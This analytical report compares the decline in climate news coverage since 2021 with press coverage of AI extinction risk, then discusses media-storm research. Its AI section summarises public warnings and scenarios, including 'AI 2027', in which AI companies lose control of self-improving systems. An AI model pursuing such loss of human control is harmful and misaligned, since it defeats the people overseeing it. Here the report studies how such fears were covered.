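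MeCCO's regional figures for 2026 are harder to use because they seem to be mislabeled. Its June issue describes falls of 28 percent or more in six of the seven regions as comparisons with June 2025. That can hardly be right, since worldwide coverage fell 13 percent in June. The figures fit the fall for the first half of the year much better. If they cover that period, coverage in Asia and Latin America, which held up fairly well in 2025, has since fallen by almost a third too.

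American outlets have cut their climate coverage especially sharply. Grist reports that the *New York Times* published 646 articles mentioning climate change in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026, a fall of 66 percent. This exaggerates the trend, because it compares the paper's peak month, just before the Glasgow climate summit, with a single recent month. FAIR's more systematic search of 248 national news sites, published by Truthdig, still found almost 32 percent less climate coverage in 2025 than in 2024.

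Television coverage fell by about as much. According to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, the big commercial networks aired 23 hours of climate coverage in 2022, their highest total, and less than eight and a half hours in 2025. The table combines figures from that study and Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2024*.

| Minutes of climate coverage | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
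|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | About 430 | 381 | 242 |
| NBC | 312 | 199 | 198 |
| ABC | 284 | 184 | 64 |
| Total, including a few minutes on Fox | 1,032 | 771 | 505 |

Media Matters added a programme to its sample in each of the last two years, which should have raised the totals. A comparison of the same programmes throughout might show a steeper fall.

### Political hostility and "climate hushing"

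Most of the decline came before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his return cannot be the main cause, even in the United States. By 2024, worldwide coverage had fallen 28 percent from its peak, nearly three quarters of the total fall up to 2025, and the American networks had cut their climate airtime by more than 40 percent. The German broadcaster DW notes that the decline began in 2022.

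Climate coverage grew during Trump's first term. His 2017 decision to leave the Paris Agreement caused one of the biggest spikes in coverage in the study of elite and local outlets, and 79 percent of the commercial networks' climate coverage that year was about his administration's words and actions. In 2025, his second administration left the agreement again, froze climate funding and weakened environmental agencies, yet only 15 percent of the networks' climate segments mentioned any of its climate actions.

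One difference is that fewer people argued back the second time. Grist describes a "climate hushing" in which businesses stopped talking about climate pledges they had recently advertised, and many Democrats in Congress dropped the phrase "climate change" from their speeches, podcasts and social media accounts. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, told the *Guardian* (in an article quoted by MeCCO) that even some leaders of climate groups advise against mentioning climate change. Political reporters depend on disputes between politicians, so they have less to report if one party attacks climate policy and the other prefers to talk about the cost of living, however much the policy changes.

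Journalists also seem to have shifted to milder language. In FAIR figures that Truthdig published, the share of stories using the stronger phrase "climate crisis" fell by about three quarters between 2021 and early 2026, while the share using "climate change" fell by a little under half between 2021 and 2025.

Critics also suspect that media owners fear the government. Allison Fisher of Media Matters told Grist that corporate owners are increasingly afraid to cross an administration that calls climate change a hoax. Trump has threatened the networks' broadcasting licences, and CBS's parent company needed government approval for a merger in 2025. Pope (2026), a co-founder of Covering Climate Now, argues that the people who own much of the world's media see no economic benefit in covering the climate.

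An owner's motives are difficult to prove, but public television offers a comparison. *PBS NewsHour* aired 88 climate segments in 2024 and 87 in 2025, while the commercial networks' total fell from 324 to 201. Of the 2025 PBS segments, 39 percent discussed the administration's climate actions. PBS had the same events to cover and was also under political attack, since the administration took away federal money for public broadcasting, but it has no parent company that needs a merger approved. The comparison is consistent with Fisher's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because *NewsHour* also has a different format and had already cut its climate coverage by 28 percent the year before.

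Coverage also fell in Britain, which American politics can't explain. By 2025, coverage in six leading British papers was down to roughly its pandemic level. Painter, the Oxford researcher, says the British government talks less about the climate because the subject has become so contested. For the rest of Europe, Fernández-Reyes, the MeCCO member in Seville, points to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made energy security the priority, and to the gains of conservative and far-right parties in 2024. He offers this as a hypothesis, though the timing of the invasion fits the start of the decline.

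### Weather without the climate

Some climate coverage has disappeared because journalists reported disasters without mentioning climate change. MeCCO's director, Boykoff, told the SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education that reporters may hesitate to make the connection, even when experts consider it clear, because climate science has become so politicised.

The networks now connect extreme weather to climate change less often. In 2023, 160 of their climate segments mentioned extreme weather. The number fell to 102 in 2024 and 53 in 2025, which accounts for nearly half of the total decline in climate segments over the two years. Yet the United States had 27 disasters costing at least a billion dollars in 2024 and 23 in 2025, two of the three highest annual totals on record.

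It is less clear that caution about the incoming president is the reason. When fires destroyed parts of Los Angeles in January 2025, only 2 of 59 network segments about them over two days mentioned the climate, but the networks had mentioned it almost as rarely in 2024, under Joe Biden. That year, they brought up climate change in 5 percent of their segments on Hurricane Milton, 2 percent of those on the July wildfires and 16 percent of those on a June heatwave.

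A lack of expertise would also reduce climate coverage. Climate scientists made 41 guest appearances in the networks' climate segments in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. News organisations with a climate or environment reporter are much more likely to connect extreme heat with climate change, according to research cited by Nieman Reports. A general reporter with an hour to file may leave climate change out because explaining it accurately takes time.

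### What journalists blame

Several proposed causes concern decisions inside newsrooms, which journalists can describe firsthand. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) reports interviews that the group's director, Mark Hertsgaard, held in early 2026 with more than 30 climate journalists in Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas, most of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. They agreed that climate coverage had become scarcer and less prominent, particularly in the United States. They blamed an overwhelming supply of other news, staff cuts, and the habit of covering whatever political leaders talk about.

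*Survey reveals gap between climate change concern and actual news coverage* (Ryley, 2026) reports similar answers from a British survey of 80 journalists and production staff in public service broadcasting. Respondents ranked climate and the environment above the health service, immigration and international conflict, but their programmes did not reflect this. More than 80 percent said crowded news agendas got in the way, and 65 percent said climate stories don't always have a clear news peg, meaning a fresh event that justifies running the story today.

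Both sources have limits. Climate reporters have an interest in more climate coverage, and Covering Climate Now exists to promote it. The British sample is small, and some of the complaints are about permanent conditions. For example, a British evening bulletin has about 26 minutes of airtime, which can't explain a decline unless competition for those minutes has grown. Ryley, who used to run Sky News, rejects the complaint about news pegs because he thinks an inquisitive journalist will always find one.

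A shortage of newsworthy events is still a plausible reason for the timing. Painter told ReportEarth that little was happening in British climate policy that would make news. In the United States, Grist suggests that the big climate law of 2022 may have reduced the sense of urgency. When governments met in Brazil for their annual climate summit in November 2025, the Trump administration sent nobody. The five American papers published fewer climate articles that month than in any other month of 2025 except May, although worldwide coverage rose slightly.

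It seems more likely that coverage fell because one kind of climate event ran out than because journalists lacked events to report. Between 2019 and 2022, there were mass protests, national pledges and new laws, which come with speeches, deadlines and votes. In 2025, the American government was dismantling its own climate policy, and PBS reported on it regularly, but cuts to a research agency are harder to film and take longer to explain.

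Boykoff also suspects that editors sense a "climate fatigue" among readers and move reporters to other subjects. An international Reuters Institute survey, summarised in the University of Oxford's *Climate interest stays high as news coverage fades, new RISJ report warns* (2025), suggests that such editors are misjudging their audience. But editors can act on a mistaken belief, and the interviews suggest that this one is partly true. A reporter at a large international outlet told Hertsgaard that it had nearly stopped publishing stories about new climate studies because "nobody was reading" them. The climate editor of BBC News, however, said that recent stories on household heat pumps and an auction for offshore wind farms had drawn huge audiences. Readers may be tired of hearing that the problem is getting worse but still interested in how it will affect their heating bills.

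### The rise and fall of the climate desk

Big news organisations used to leave climate coverage to a few science or environment reporters. In the past decade, several of them created climate desks, teams with their own editors. Mooney describes the expansion in *The Washington Post and the tragic decline of newspapers*. The *New York Times* set up an independent climate team in 2017. In 2022, the Associated Press announced a large expansion, the *Washington Post* enlarged its team to more than 30 journalists, and NPR, the American public radio network, founded its climate desk.

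Three of these newsrooms were expanding their desks in the year after coverage peaked. By 2024, before any of the large layoffs described below, worldwide coverage had fallen 28 percent from its peak. Staff cuts therefore can't have started the decline, though they may well have deepened it and could make it last.

CBS made its cuts in two rounds. In October 2025, soon after the merger, the new owners made Bari Weiss, founder of the opinion and news site The Free Press, editor-in-chief of CBS News. Later that month they began laying off about 1,000 people across the parent company. SEJ's *CBS News Just Gutted Its Climate Team* reports that four of the six people on the climate team lost their jobs. In a memo quoted in Media Matters' *CBS' leadership in broadcast news climate coverage is chipping away*, the company's head described dropping roles "no longer aligned with our evolving priorities".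 The last dedicated climate correspondent, David Schechter, lost his job in the spring of 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *CBS axed its last climate reporting pillar*). That round cut about 6 percent of the network's staff while its ratings were falling.

The *Washington Post*'s layoffs in February 2026 included 14 climate journalists, or 74 percent of the climate desk according to Nieman Reports. This implies that the desk shrank from about 19 people to about 5. If Mooney's figure of more than 30 counts the same kinds of job, the *Post* had already lost over a third of its climate staff before these layoffs.

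NPR made milder cuts in May 2026, after Congress had withdrawn federal funding from public media. It eliminated 28 positions through layoffs and buyouts, including two on the climate team, one of them the top editor's. The team's remaining eight members joined the national desk.

All three organisations were short of money or under orders to save it, so they might have lost climate reporters even if nobody had turned against the subject. But the proportions suggest that money was not the only reason. The *Post* laid off almost half of its newsroom but three quarters of its climate desk, and CBS cut two thirds of its climate team in a single round. Managers evidently saw climate as one of the easier subjects to give up.

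The effect on output is easiest to see at CBS. The network aired 78 climate segments in the first nine months of 2025, almost nine a month, but only 7 in the three months after Weiss took over. At its earlier pace, it would have aired about 19 more, roughly a sixth of the commercial networks' 123-segment drop that year. Most of the drop must have had other causes. ABC, for example, cut its climate airtime by 65 percent even though, according to a correction in Covering Climate Now's paper, the core of its climate team is still in place.

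The clearest evidence that resources affect climate coverage comes from poorer countries. Covering Climate Now gave 21 newsrooms in Africa, Asia and Latin America free access to Agence France-Presse's climate stories for a year. The newsrooms ran 2,875 of these stories, or between two and three a week each. There was no comparison group, so some may have replaced other climate stories, but the newsrooms evidently had room for climate news and were willing to run it.

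### Whether the amount of coverage matters

Suzannah Evans Comfort and Jill Hopke, the journalism professors who wrote the Nieman Reports article, think that the health of climate journalism depends on who does the reporting and that counting articles misses the real danger. Overworked general reporters may go on mentioning climate change in passing, so the totals could hold steady after a newsroom has lost everyone who understands the subject. Counts can also leave out excellent work. A long multimedia report in the *Wall Street Journal* on the floods that melting glaciers cause in Nepal contained none of the usual search terms.

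Two CBS segments that would count equally in a tally of climate coverage illustrate what they fear. In 2024, Schechter interviewed a man whose mother had died in her apartment during a heatwave because the building's air conditioning had not been turned on. In January 2026, after most of the climate team had gone, the network ran a segment about polar bears that were thriving despite melting sea ice, and the anchor ended it by saying that experts had been wrong before.

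Their argument is weaker where they dismiss short-term changes as small next to the low level of coverage over forty years. In the study of elite and local outlets, climate's share of the news more than doubled between 2011 and 2022, a large change for the subject even if a small one for the news as a whole. A cut of a third or more also matters more when a subject gets so little coverage to begin with.

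A strong climate desk doesn't guarantee much coverage either. The *New York Times* still has a dedicated climate team, and Covering Climate Now lists it among the outlets that still cover the subject robustly, yet it publishes far fewer climate articles than it did in 2021. Its reporters may be producing fewer but better stories, which Mooney thinks can happen when an administration takes more effort to investigate. That would be an improvement in the journalism, but if agenda-setting research is right, people judge a subject's importance partly by how often it comes up, and a few outstanding investigations are a poor substitute for regular mentions.

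Comfort and Hopke are somewhat encouraged by specialist outlets, such as Grist and Inside Climate News, and by reporters who start their own. Tracy Wholf, a climate producer whom CBS laid off in 2025, now helps make a video podcast for the climate newsletter Heated. People who already care about climate change can find her work, but most viewers of the CBS evening news will probably never look for it.

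## How AI extinction risk moved from specialist circles into major outlets

While climate coverage was rising towards its 2021 peak, newspapers only occasionally mentioned the idea that AI could kill everyone, usually because a famous scientist or businessman had brought it up. The idea became a major story over eleven weeks in the spring of 2023. A year later, journalists were writing that the people who feared extinction had lost the argument, and the subject stayed fairly quiet until September 2026. The evidence for this history is reasonable up to the end of 2023 and much weaker afterwards, because nobody seems to have published a count of extinction stories for any later year.

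### Before 2014

The longest record comes from *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023). Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched the newspaper archive Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". (An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) She found over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, an average of little more than a hundred a year. The five American newspapers that MeCCO tracks would publish 2,000 climate articles in about six months at their November 2025 rate.

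Her total could be too low, because the search misses any article that refers to "the end of the human race" instead of existential risk, or too high, because it catches articles that only mention AI in a list of dangers. The timeline is probably more reliable than the total, and it shows interest increasing only from about 2017.

Nerlich then narrowed the search to British newspapers, which left about 200 articles. The earliest appeared in the *Daily Telegraph* in October 2007 and was about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku. Its tone was more excited than fearful, with a headline about having "the power of the gods". One of Kaku's guests was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whom the British press kept quoting about AI for the next fifteen years.

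The subject gained further attention in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. AI was one of the four main threats the centre studied, along with climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covers thirty years of news articles, in which optimistic pieces about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds multiplied after 2009.

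### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

In May 2014, the *Independent* published a warning by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They tied the warning to a Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, since no real AI system of the time could have alarmed a newspaper reader.

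Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. He argued that if machines became much cleverer than people, they could design even cleverer machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that humans might not be able to control. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and from 2015 his name appeared more often in the British articles Nerlich studied, alongside Rees and Bostrom.

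The first open letter in her account dates from the summer of 2015, when Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists warned of a military AI arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. A weapon that picks its own targets can be terrible without threatening everybody, but newspapers readily combined this danger with the risk of extinction. On the weekend the *Sunday Times* covered the letter, *The Times* quoted Musk calling AI our "biggest existential threat".

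These warnings gave reporters people to quote but not much to follow up. In 2017, when Musk and 115 other specialists again called for a ban on autonomous weapons, the *Guardian* observed that people thought AI's destructive potential was distant. Nerlich suggests that coverage rose around then because of progress in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms. In October 2017, for example, the *Financial Times* quoted Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" at the start of a story about a DeepMind program that had taught itself the board game Go.

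Even so, it remained a specialist subject. When the *Guardian* wrote about Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in April 2020, it described him as one of a tiny number of academics in the field. Ord thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from AI than from climate change. As late as September 2022, Rees told the *Sunday Telegraph* that we were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

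### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Television stories about chatbots became nearly daily in early 2023, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), with the business channel CNBC running the most. In February, the *New York Times* put a disturbing conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's new chatbot on the front page. None of this was about extinction, but more journalists were now covering AI and more of their readers had tried it.

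On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. A second impressive system within four months made it easier for readers to imagine that more would follow, and harder to treat ChatGPT as a clever one-off.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By 1 April, the *Financial Times* had reported more than a thousand eminent signatories, including Musk, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Companies and governments could accept or reject a pause, whereas nobody could really refuse Hawking's earlier request to take the danger seriously. Reporters therefore had a dispute to cover and a question to put to every AI executive and minister.

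On 29 March, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had been writing about the danger for over twenty years. He thought a six-month pause was far too little and wanted to shut down all large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This was the extreme position, and it made the pause look rather moderate. The article also shifted the argument to extinction, whereas the pause letter had concerned a wider range of risks.

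Yudkowsky was easy to dismiss as an outsider who had never built a leading AI system, but Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks had helped make the modern systems possible. At the start of May, Hinton left Google and warned of the existential risk. Reporters could treat him as a defector, because he had given up a senior job at a leading company and was warning about technology he had devoted his career to. His resignation also gave them a personal story tied to a specific date.

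On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had chosen the wording with some care. He told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message" (quoted in CJR's *Q&A*, 2023). The signatories disagreed about what the threat would look like and how to stop it, so a longer text would have lost some of them. Heaven reports in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (*MIT Technology Review*) that Hendrycks avoided the vaguer phrase "existential risk" because it can mean different things to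 different people, and he wanted to make clear that the sentence was not about tanking the economy.

This consensus was possible because the statement contained no specific demands. An executive could sign it and continue training larger models. Critics pointed this out immediately, and some suspected that the statement had been written to allow it.

### How large the wave was

In June, *Time* ran a cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted. Early that month, an adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years, and many newspapers reported the warning. Nerlich describes a cartoon from those weeks in which one man in a pub tells another about it and adds that at least they can stop worrying about climate change. Heaven concluded that once-extreme views had become mainstream talking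 points, though he also quoted scientists who dismissed such views, including Meta's Yann LeCun, who called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous".

Readers were evidently interested. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who considers the whole episode a panic, collected several examples for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A *Guardian* writer said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay against the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Writers mention their successes more often than their failures, so we can't infer from these figures how the average extinction story did. But editors see readership figures every day, and figures like these would encourage them to commission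 more such stories.

García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues (2026) provide monthly figures for Spain in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*. They collected 2,705 articles mentioning AI that six Spanish newspapers published from December 2022 to November 2023, searched them for the word "risk", and sorted the passages that identified who or what AI might harm into seven categories. The largest was "Risks to civilisation and humanity", with 152 of 547 mentions. The number of mentions per AI article shows how concentrated they were.

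| Period | AI articles | Mentions of risks to civilisation and humanity | Mentions per 100 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 234 | 25 | 11 |
| May 2023 | 316 | 31 | 10 |
| November 2023 | 411 | 42 | 10 |
| The other nine months together | 1,744 | 54 | 3 |

The three peak months accounted for almost two thirds of the mentions. The rate in those months was also about three times as high as in the rest of the year, so newspapers were paying more attention to this danger in particular, not just writing more about AI.

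Even at the peak, few AI articles raised a risk to humanity in these terms. The 2,705 articles contained 152 mentions, so the share was at most about one in 18, and lower if some articles mentioned it more than once. The category is also broader than extinction, since it includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage. But the count excludes articles that described the end of humanity without using the word "risk".

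García-Orosa and colleagues attribute the peaks to the two open letters and to the British AI Safety Summit in November. The pause letter came out late in March, so an April peak makes sense. Their explanation for May is less convincing. The extinction statement appeared on May 30, leaving newspapers only two days to report it that month, and June is not among the high months the study identifies. Hinton's resignation probably contributed more to the May figure, and Sam Altman's appearance before Congress may have too. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked lawmakers to regulate AI.

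The increase in coverage also varied across types of journalism. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that opinion articles about short-term risks increased markedly after the release of ChatGPT, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. Most of the articles did not argue about risk, but one accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. In the three American newspapers of the "apocalypse" study, AI overtook nuclear war that year as a subject of apocalyptic language, but news reports, opinion columns and headlines may not have followed the same trend everywhere.

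### Governments take it up

By the autumn of 2023, politicians had adopted the language. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, a critical account from a campaign group, dates the change in Brussels to September, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the extinction framing, which was absent from earlier American and EU policy documents. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who study the assumptions behind predictions of AI catastrophe, also note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the May statement.

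At the beginning of November, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present signed a declaration on managing AI's risks together. The summit gave political correspondents a reason to cover the danger, because they could report on the leaders, the declaration and who would attend. The Spanish newspapers mentioned government and regulator voices in the debate on AI risk 50 times that month, up from a previous high of 30 in May.

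November was the highest month in the Spanish data, but the summit doesn't fully explain the peak. In mid-November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. García-Orosa and colleagues connect that crisis mainly with concern about institutions and the economy. But many reporters wondered whether the board had acted out of fear of what the company was building, and some of the 42 mentions may well come from their stories.

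### What happened in 2024

In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) still opened by observing that no technology this dangerous had drawn so much money so quickly since the atomic bomb, and that AI's creators admitted it could wipe out our species. But by May, Axios had published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024).

Axios treated Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI as proof that the worriers were finished. He was the last influential leader there known for questioning Altman's push to release AI fast. A year earlier, the famous scientist Geoffrey Hinton had set off global alarm when he left a leading AI company. One difference is that Hinton used his departure to warn the public. Axios emphasises another, that people had become familiar with the limits and frustrations of the AI tools they used, so predictions of doom seemed far-fetched.

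Other accounts of 2024 also describe a decline in alarm about AI. According to the opening of a TechCrunch review, republished in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, the industry's practical and prosperous vision of AI drowned out the warnings. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt describes a panic that peaked and then collapsed. At the end of 2023, she had hoped for a backlash. She judges the peak mainly by the campaigners' policy proposals, so news coverage may have peaked at a different time.

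These accounts describe a mood and can't be converted into a percentage. Axios was writing mostly about who held power in the industry, not about how often newspapers mentioned extinction. The closest thing to a measurement is the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024), which showed in April that the company had largely disappeared from television news. That probably meant fewer stories about extinction too, but its chart doesn't measure them.

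Weiss-Blatt's explanation for the backlash resembles the third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which people realise what a solution would cost. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models liable for catastrophic harm. Acting on the fear would now impose costs on a well-organised group. Start-ups and academics complained that the bill would strangle innovation and open-source software, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. But Axios had declared the fight over in May, before the argument about the bill was at its loudest, so the bill may have deepened a decline that had already begun.

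Two changes make the decline even harder to measure. Weiss-Blatt reports that campaigners learned to talk less about human extinction and more about "catastrophic dual-use" and national security. A search for "extinction" would miss the newer language, much as a search for "climate change" misses British articles about net zero. Total AI coverage was also growing. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated tracker of news reports, shows that incidents in which AI caused harm appeared in more stories but in a smaller share of all AI news. The same could have happened to stories about extinction, in which case some of the "drowning out" was due to growth in other AI news.

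### The scenario, the book and the statement of 2025

In April 2025, several researchers led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published "AI 2027". It ran to 71 pages, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), and presented a scenario for the next few years, almost month by month, in which AI companies automated their own research and lost control of the result. Critics could call earlier warnings vague because they lacked dates and a sequence of events, but "AI 2027" gave both. It was still circulating in August, when *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) quoted Tegmark, by then president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that we were "two years away from something we could lose control over".

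In September, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its argument was close to that of the *Time* article, but a book brings interviews, reviews and a publicity tour. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined the book and "AI 2027" as the year's main claims that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would destroy humanity or make it obsolete.

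The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This restored the demand that the 2023 extinction statement had left out. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the list was more surprising this time because it also included Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

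How much coverage all this produced is unknown, though Google search data offers a clue. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025 and an equally sharp drop on 2 August. None of the year's three events fits those dates, and public alarm rarely stops overnight, so a change in Google's data seems at least as likely an explanation as a real wave of interest.

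Any coverage the three events won doesn't seem to have lasted. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and said that we had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The text introduced Soares, whose book had come out six months before. Someone introducing a guest has a reason to exaggerate the silence, because it makes him look like the last person still giving the warning. Still, the claim would have made little sense if the book had put extinction back in the headlines.

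### The first eight months of 2026

The best tracking for this period comes from the campaigners themselves. In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe describes a database that he and his colleagues on MIRI's communications team started in January. In six months they added roughly 3,400 articles, opinion pieces and videos about AI. The language model Claude listed up to four underlying assumptions in each, and once a week it grouped the assumptions and ranked the groups.

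On 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect was afraid that AI would end humanity, and Howe saw a modest rise in articles that shared this concern. Articles calling the fear dangerous scaremongering, or a cynical way for AI companies to raise their valuations, soon outnumbered them. Coverage of AI had risen much more at the end of February, after reports that the American military had used Claude in its assault on Iran, but those articles were about AI as the key to winning battles.

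Howe calls his method crude and cautions readers against relying on it too heavily. His team chose which pieces to include, and the weekly rankings show only how the frames compare. Yet MIRI would surely have liked to report that the extinction frame was becoming more prominent, so its finding of a small, short-lived rise is somewhat credible.

Then, in September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that reached tens of millions of people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. This was more than three years after *Time*'s cover, so the coverage of 2023 had apparently either failed to reach most of these people or left little impression on them.

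### Which explanation fits best

**Capable products in public use** explain why 2023 was so different from 2015. Hawking and Musk were at least as famous as Hinton and used equally strong words, but in 2015 few people had used anything that resembled the machines they feared. Heaven remarks that AI doom tends to follow AI hype, and the rise in coverage around 2017 also followed technical progress. But products don't explain the later decline, because coverage of extinction risk fell even though the systems of 2024 and 2025 were better than GPT-4 and had far more users. If Axios was right that daily use made people less afraid, popular products may even have contributed to that decline.

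**Government action** came too late to have started the wave of coverage, since the Bletchley summit took place five months after the extinction statement, but it seems to have prolonged it. The Spanish newspapers mentioned risks to humanity most often in the month of the summit, so government action may also have increased the coverage.

**Organised campaigning** is a stronger explanation than the Spanish count of voices suggests. Charities and other non-governmental groups supplied only 3.8 percent of the voices in that debate, but two such groups wrote the pause letter and the extinction statement, then let more famous people speak publicly. These documents put existing opinions into a dated text that reporters could use. Money alone did not buy coverage, though. Weiss-Blatt counts $1.6 billion in funding and hundreds of organisations, and she describes the campaign as still expanding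 in 2024, the year in which she thinks the panic collapsed. Much of her total was not a publicity budget, and about two fifths of it came from one cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute.

Elite endorsement fits the timing of the coverage best, provided it is new and comes from people who build the technology. Hinton's resignation and the company heads' signatures met both conditions. By 2025, a warning from Hinton or another book by Yudkowsky no longer surprised editors, though the warnings were as grave as before. The attack on Altman's home also supports this explanation. It was violent, dramatic and easy to film, but it involved no insider endorsement and led to very little coverage of extinction risk.

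"AI 2027" told a detailed and alarming story, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI employee, yet it does not seem to have set off a wave of coverage comparable to that of 2023. Perhaps Kokotajlo was not well known enough, or the year between his departure and the scenario's publication was too long. Coverage may also have been heavier than the scattered evidence suggests. A monthly count of extinction stories from 2023 to 2026 would show whether it was.

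## What starts a wave of coverage and what keeps it going

Climate coverage rises every year around the UN climate summit, and that schedule explains much of the pattern. Coverage of AI extinction risk has surged twice, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026, and the second surge took only a day or two. The AI pattern looks more like what researchers call a media storm, a sudden, large and temporary rise in coverage of one subject across many outlets.

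### What counts as a media storm

*Two faces of media attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) turns the idea of a media storm into a test. Coverage of a subject has to grow by at least 150 percent from one week to the next, for example from 40 stories to 100. It also has to take up a large share of the news and stay high for at least a week. A true storm should appear in several outlets at once. For a group of five big American newspapers, a workable minimum is 100 articles in the first week, or about three a day per paper.

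They applied the test to American and Belgian news and found that media storms followed a similar pattern in both. Coverage jumps, then changes less abruptly than ordinary news coverage does. The average storm in the *New York Times* lasted 16 days.

A media storm is poor evidence that a problem has got worse. In the decade before 2014, the *New York Times* published a little over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force. It published 179 in August 2014 alone, after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, and 860 in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. American police killed more than 1,000 people a year throughout, including the years in between, when there was less coverage.

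### How a storm feeds itself

Once a media storm starts, editors lower their standards for related stories. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) lists this as one of the two main mechanisms that researchers have proposed. In an ordinary week, an editor might reject an interview with an AI researcher who fears the worst. When such fears are already widely discussed, the same editor would readily run the interview, an old survey of experts, or a story about a minor incident at an AI company. Coverage therefore grows faster than the number of events.

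Outlets also copy one another. Editors watch their rivals and find it hard to leave out a story that leads another outlet's evening bulletin. In the media storms that Litterer and colleagues studied, an average of 76 American outlets covered each story. Coverage typically peaked within the first few days and took at least two weeks to fade. It built up more gradually when journalists could see the event coming, as with a trial verdict.

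Reactions further prolong a wave of coverage. A senator comments on the original event, a company replies to the senator, and each statement is a new event to report. Some reporters also stay with the subject and start to investigate. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news organisations kept journalists in the region for weeks, and these journalists went on to report on racial inequality in housing and failures at the federal disaster agency.

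Most dramatic events never start a media storm. Researchers have compared events that did with similar events that didn't, and their findings suggest that three conditions must coincide. The event must be newsworthy in itself, the public must already care about something connected to it, and the news must have room for the story while politicians, celebrities or campaigners spread it. This is a useful checklist but a weak theory, because the researchers already knew whether a storm had followed when they rated each event's conditions.

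### What triggers climate coverage

Researchers know more about what triggers climate coverage than about what triggers AI coverage, because they have decades of data on climate coverage. In *What drives media attention for climate change?*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013) calculated the monthly share of articles about climate change in two leading newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010. They then used time series regression to estimate how much each possible trigger changed that share, holding the others constant.

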